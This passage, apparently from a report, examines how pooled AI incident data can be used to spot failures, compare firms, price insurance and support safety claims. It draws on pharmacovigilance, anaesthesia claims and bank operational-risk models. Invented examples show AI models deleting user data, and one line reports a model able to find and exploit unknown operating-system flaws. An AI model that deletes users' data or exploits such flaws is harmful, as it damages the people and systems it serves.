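| Comparing firms | Underreporting that is equal at every firm | Differences in detection, definitions or the difficulty of tasks |
| Pricing insurance | Missing incidents that would never lead to a claim, and unrelated errors about individual customers | Shared failures, and a change in the rate before the policy ends |
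| Supporting a safety claim before release | Almost none | Underreporting, and a new system that differs from those in the pool |
| Estimating catastrophe | Almost none | A short record, and a wrong assumption about the largest losses |

### Spotting a new failure without knowing exposure

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a failure can happen. Finding suspicious patterns among thousands of reports is harder, because widely used products get more reports. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a veterinary drug, gives an example from human medicine. In 2024, there were 727 reports of adverse reactions to paracetamol and 10 to meloxicam, another painkiller. The difference may just mean that people take paracetamol more often.

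*Disproportionality analysis* avoids this problem by comparing shares of reports. The usual measure is the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR). It is the share of reports about a drug that involve a given type of reaction, divided by the share of reports about other drugs that involve the same reaction. The next table applies the PRR to two invented AI models.

| | Reports of deleted data | Other reports | Total |
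|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Model Y | 40 | 760 | 800 |

**PRR = (30 / 200) / (40 / 800) = 15% / 5% = 3**

Deleted data make up three times as large a share of the reports about X as of the reports about other systems, which is a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 3. Before treating such a ratio as a warning sign, researchers often require a PRR of at least 2, at least three cases, a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 (a measure of how unlikely the pattern is to be chance) and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses these criteria. X meets them all, with a chi-squared of about 25 and an interval of 1.9 to 4.7, so its developer should investigate the deletions.

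The calculation doesn't require the number of tasks either model performed. Underreporting also doesn't change the result if it affects all of a model's failures equally. If users had reported half as many of X's failures of every kind, the table would show 15 reports of deleted data out of 100, which is still 15%.

But a PRR of 3 does not mean that X deletes data three times as often as Y. Suppose X and Y each performed 40 million tasks. X would then have 0.75 reported deletions per million tasks, and Y would have 1. X's PRR is high only because X has far fewer reports of other failures than Y does.

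Publicity can also hide a real problem. If a news story prompts 400 extra complaints that X is rude, the share of X's reports that involve deleted data falls to 5% (30 of 600). The PRR drops to 1 and the signal disappears, although X deletes as much data as before.

Medical researchers often overlook these limits. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, several publications have wrongly used the method to infer causes, calculate how often reactions occur or rank risks. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, describe a guideline written in response to such errors. An AI pool that publishes PRRs should present them as reasons to investigate.

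### Tracking one firm and comparing several

Tracking one firm over time, like comparing versions, works only if the firm's reporting probability stays roughly constant. A change in monitoring can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose a firm has 100 failures one year and detects 20% of them. The next year, it has 50 failures and installs a better monitor that detects 60%. The recorded number rises from 20 to 30, although the system failed half as often.

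Hospitals have the same problem with infections after surgery. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of research on bowel operations, explains that recorded infection rates can rise when hospitals register more cases or look for infections after patients go home. It also cites a study that found higher infection rates where audits were better. AI firms have an advantage because they can run a new monitor over their old logs to see how many of last year's failures it would have caught.

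Comparisons between firms are less reliable because they also require the firms to have similar reporting probabilities. The next table compares two firms that each performed 10 million tasks.

| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 40 | 100 |
| Share detected and reported | 80% | 20% |
| Reported failures | 32 | 20 |
| True failures per million tasks | 4 | 10 |
| Reported failures per million tasks | 3.2 | 2 |

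Ranking firms by reported rate would put the careless firm first. It would also reward the careful firm for looking less hard, since cutting its detection rate from 80% to 40% would lower its reported rate to 1.6 and move it into first place. The ranking of firms A, B and C reversed for the same reason once an audit showed how little A reported.

Surgical registries have tried to guard against this. *Elective cholecystectomy benchmarks*, a nationwide study of gallbladder operations, set its benchmarks using top-performing units, but did not count a unit as a top performer if it had recorded no severe complications. It also excluded units with too much missing data. The first rule removes units that fail to record complications, but it can also exclude good ones. A unit that performs 20 operations, each with a 2% risk of a severe complication, has a 67% chance of seeing none.

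Penalties based on recorded complications may not identify the worst hospitals either. A US programme cuts payments to hospitals where patients acquire too many conditions such as infections. *Hospital-Acquired Condition Rate of Admitting Facility Does Not Predict Mortality* cites a comparison in which mortality was 9% at both penalised and unpenalised hospitals. Mortality is only a rough check on a measure of complications, but the penalties also did not reduce later complications.

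To compare firms, the pool's operators should therefore estimate failure rates from sampled logs, correct them for the classifier's sensitivity at each firm, and adjust for the type of work. If they can't do this, they should show each firm its own trend and not publish a ranking.

### Pricing insurance

An insurer needs to know how often failures lead to claims and what those claims cost. If nobody notices an agent's error, the insurer pays nothing, so leaving that error out of the pooled data does not distort the premium. Unrelated mistakes about individual customers also tend to average out across a large portfolio.

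Trout and colleagues warn that a single price for everyone can still fail. Suppose an insurer covers 50 careful firms that cost it $1,000 a year each and 50 careless ones that cost $3,000. It charges them all $2,000, which exactly covers the claims. The careful firms then notice they are overpaying and leave, and the insurer loses $1,000 a year on each firm that remains. It therefore needs a way to tell careful firms from careless ones.

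Trout and colleagues argue that past losses won't be enough for insurers to predict claims, because AI changes too fast for actuarial (statistical) models. They propose that insurers use agents' scores on performance tests as "quasi-actuarial data". Their argument seems to undercut their plan for a shared incident database, because pooled loss data would go out of date just as quickly.

Past losses can still be useful when incident rates change quickly. Suppose the rate halves every year and an insurer's data are nine months old on average. Its estimate will be about 70% too high, but an actuary who knows the trend can correct for it. Sudden changes are much harder to allow for. Trout and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. Records of insurance claims involving earlier models would not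 have shown how much that ability would cost insurers.

The two proposals can work together if insurers use the database to estimate how many claims to expect from a given test score. Insurers can't set a price from the score alone, because an agent that fails 2% of test tasks could produce almost any number of claims. The next table uses invented data for three older versions of an agent and a new one to show how a pool could link scores to claims.

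| Version | Share of test tasks failed | Claims per million real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 4 |
| 2 | 4% | 2 |
| 3 | 2% | 1 |
| 4 (new) | 1% | 0.5 (predicted) |

In the old data, each percentage point of test failures corresponds to 0.5 claims per million tasks. The insurer can therefore estimate a rate for version 4 from its test score before any customer has used it. Claims from versions 1 to 3 remain useful after the developer withdraws those versions, because the estimate requires only that the relationship between scores and claims stay the same.

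But that relationship may not last. A developer could train version 4 on tasks that resemble the test, which would raise its score more than it improves its work. Customers might also trust the better agent with riskier jobs. If these jobs are three times as likely to cause a claim, version 4's rate would be 1.5 per million, higher than version 3's. The pool would need incident data to check the relationship with every release, so using evaluation scores makes good incident data more necessary.

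A pool can also measure things that change more slowly than the models, such as the cost of settling a lawsuit. Trout and colleagues suggest combining AI incidents with decades of claims about product liability, professional negligence and intellectual property. The older claims are probably more useful for estimating the cost of a claim than the number of claims.

Nuclear power offers some support for pricing insurance without a long record of incidents. Insurers estimated early on that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years. According to Trout and colleagues, a later study found that this estimate was within the right order of magnitude, unlike a government estimate of once in 20,000. They credit the insurers' engineers and on-site inspections for some of this accuracy. But this is only one case, and nuclear reactors changed much more slowly than AI agents do.

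### What cyber insurance and anaesthesia show

Trout and colleagues cite cyber insurance as a warning of what happens when insurers don't share data. Insurers kept their incident records to themselves for years, and major ones formed CyberAcuView only in 2021. Global premiums have barely reached $16 billion, and insurers pass half of that to reinsurers. For businesses with a policy, insurance covers only 28% of the losses in an average breach.

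This is weak evidence for pooling, because the market had other problems. Insurers used inconsistent policy language and were slow to demand basic security. Trout and colleagues think that earlier pressure to adopt measures such as multi-factor authentication could have reduced the surge in ransomware that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. Pooled claims from earlier years might not have predicted that surge.

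Even the total size of cyber losses is unclear. Trout and colleagues put it in the tens of trillions of dollars and say insurance covers between 1% and 10%. At the low end, insurance would cover 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, which is about six times annual cyber insurance premiums. Either the figures cover different periods or kinds of loss, or at least one is wrong.

Anaesthesia is a more encouraging example. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists and insurers began the Closed Claims Project, which collects confidential records of finished claims and looks for ways to prevent similar injuries. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted its recommendations. Deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues report that many people consider a major reason for the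 drop to be the project and similar efforts by insurers.

The claims themselves can't show that anaesthesia became safer, because they don't include the operations that went well. Trout and colleagues note that death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32% of claims between the 1970s and the 1990s. This could have happened without any fall in the number of severe injuries:

| | Severe claims | Other claims | Total | Severe share |
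|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 560 | 440 | 1,000 | 56% |
| Later period | 560 | 1,190 | 1,750 | 32% |

The evidence for greater safety comes from the death rates, which have a denominator. Other researchers who use claims data acknowledge that the data lack one. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* explains that US records of malpractice payments cannot give a rate because they don't show how many procedures surgeons performed. *Beyond complication rates*, which studied compensation claims after neurosurgery, adds that such data miss injuries for which nobody filed a claim.

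The project therefore supports pooling claims to find out what goes wrong and how to prevent it. It offers much less support for using pooled claims to calculate how often AI systems fail. An insurer can still calculate claims per policyholder, because it knows how many customers it covers. That rate may be enough to set a premium, even if nobody knows the rate per operation or task.

### Supporting a safety claim before release

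A developer might use a pool's base rate to argue that a new agent is safe enough to release. This argument depends on the absolute rate, so very few errors cancel out. Underreporting is especially dangerous because it makes every agent in the pool look safer. If the new agent has tools or abilities that no earlier one had, the pool's rate also describes a different class of system.

A lack of reports is also poor evidence that no failures occurred. *Incidence of epidural haematoma and neurological injury in cardiovascular patients* criticises an earlier estimate of a rare complication of anaesthesia for assuming that the complication had not happened in heart surgery because nobody had reported it. The review instead counted only larger studies that stated whether the complication had occurred, since such a statement showed that somebody had looked for it.

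A pool could help more by recording how accurate developers' earlier forecasts were. Suppose it covers ten past releases, and each had a first-year incident rate between one and eight times what its developer had predicted. If a developer now predicts 0.1 incidents per million tasks, a regulator should plan for anything up to 0.8. Even that could be too low, because if the new release is no different in kind from the other ten, there is a one in 11 chance that its forecast will be too low by a larger factor than any of theirs.

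### Why regulators stopped relying on banks' models

Bank regulators have relied on pooled losses to predict extreme ones. Basel II let banks set capital with an internal model, an option called the Advanced Measurement Approach. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* required the model to estimate a loss that a bank would exceed in only one year in 1,000. Banks needed at least five years of their own data, or three when they first used the approach.

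In March 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed ending the option. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) says the main reasons were that the approach was complex and that banks modelled their losses in such different ways that nobody could compare the results. This had made capital figures more variable and eroded confidence in them. The Committee adopted a replacement in December 2017. PwC's *Operational risk* (2018) adds that the financial crisis showed that some banks held too little capital for these losses, and that losses from misconduct were difficult to model.

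The replacement bases capital mainly on a measure of the bank's income. It uses loss data only in a multiplier, which depends on the bank's average annual losses over ten years. The multiplier is 1 if those losses are at the level the formula treats as normal for the bank's size, and only about 1.24 if they are twice that level. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* also allows national regulators to set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, in which case past losses have no effect on capital.

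The statistical problem was that the record was too short. Ten years of data have about a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-thousand year. A single huge loss usually dominates a year that bad, so a bank with 20 significant losses a year needs to know the size that only about one loss in 20,000 exceeds. After ten years it has recorded only 200 losses, so it has to assume a mathematical shape for the distribution and extend the curve far beyond its data.

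Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2014), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, show how little the data can determine. They fitted a common type of curve to one US bank's losses and found that many versions fitted almost equally well. Depending on the version, the bank needed $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion of capital. Running more computer simulations cannot show which curve is right, though it does reduce sampling error. Greselin, Piacenza and Zitikis (2019), in *Practice Oriented and Monte Carlo Based Estimation of the Value-at-Risk*, study how many simulations a bank needs for that purpose.

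Pooling doesn't solve the problem either. ORX had 65 members when Ames and colleagues wrote. Even if each had contributed ten years of data, and their risks were identical and independent, there would be about an even chance that none had experienced a one-in-a-thousand year. *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, by Cope, Mignola and colleagues, considered both banks' own data and outside data, and found many of the problems "insurmountable". Giulio Mignola, who also chaired ORX, told a conference that the standard was fundamentally flawed, according to Central Banking's *Basel’s ‘99.9% standard’ for op risk is unreliable, says ORX chief*. His criticism is more convincing because he had every reason to defend the value of pooled data.

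Pooling also meant that a huge loss at one bank could raise the capital requirements that other banks calculated with their models. Ames and colleagues point out that fines for rigging LIBOR, an important interest rate, could affect the requirements of banks that had no part in setting it. ORX had removed details that might have identified the bank involved, so other members could not easily show that the loss was irrelevant to them. Members of an AI pool would have the same difficulty after a disaster if the pool hid what the agent was doing.

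### Frequencies and extreme losses

The banks' failure is much weaker evidence against estimating ordinary incident rates. With 200 independent losses in ten years, a bank can estimate its average number of losses per year with a standard error of about 7%, whereas the estimates of its capital in Ames and colleagues' example differ by a factor of ten. Ames and colleagues call the modelling of frequency "largely uncontroversial", but warn that the standard model ignores clusters of related losses and that old data may not reflect later improvements in controls.

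The Committee's complaint about comparability does apply to frequencies. If every AI developer chose its own definitions, denominator and corrections, their rates would be as hard to compare as the banks' capital figures. A pool should therefore calculate all its members' rates with the same method.

Ames and colleagues suggest that banks estimate extreme losses by starting with a less extreme one, such as a loss they would exceed in one year in 20, and multiplying it by a factor that regulators choose. Choosing the factor would still require judgement, but every bank would use the same one, and a single new loss would change the result less.

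An AI pool could treat near misses in a similar way, though the judgement would matter even more. Suppose it records 400 serious near misses a year. If one in 1,000 such events turns into a catastrophe, the world can expect one every two and a half years; if one in 100,000 does, it's one every 250 years. The pool can measure the number of near misses fairly well, but its data can't show which rate is right until catastrophes have happened. Until then, the estimate depends on experts' analysis of how a near miss could escalate and which safeguards would have to fail.
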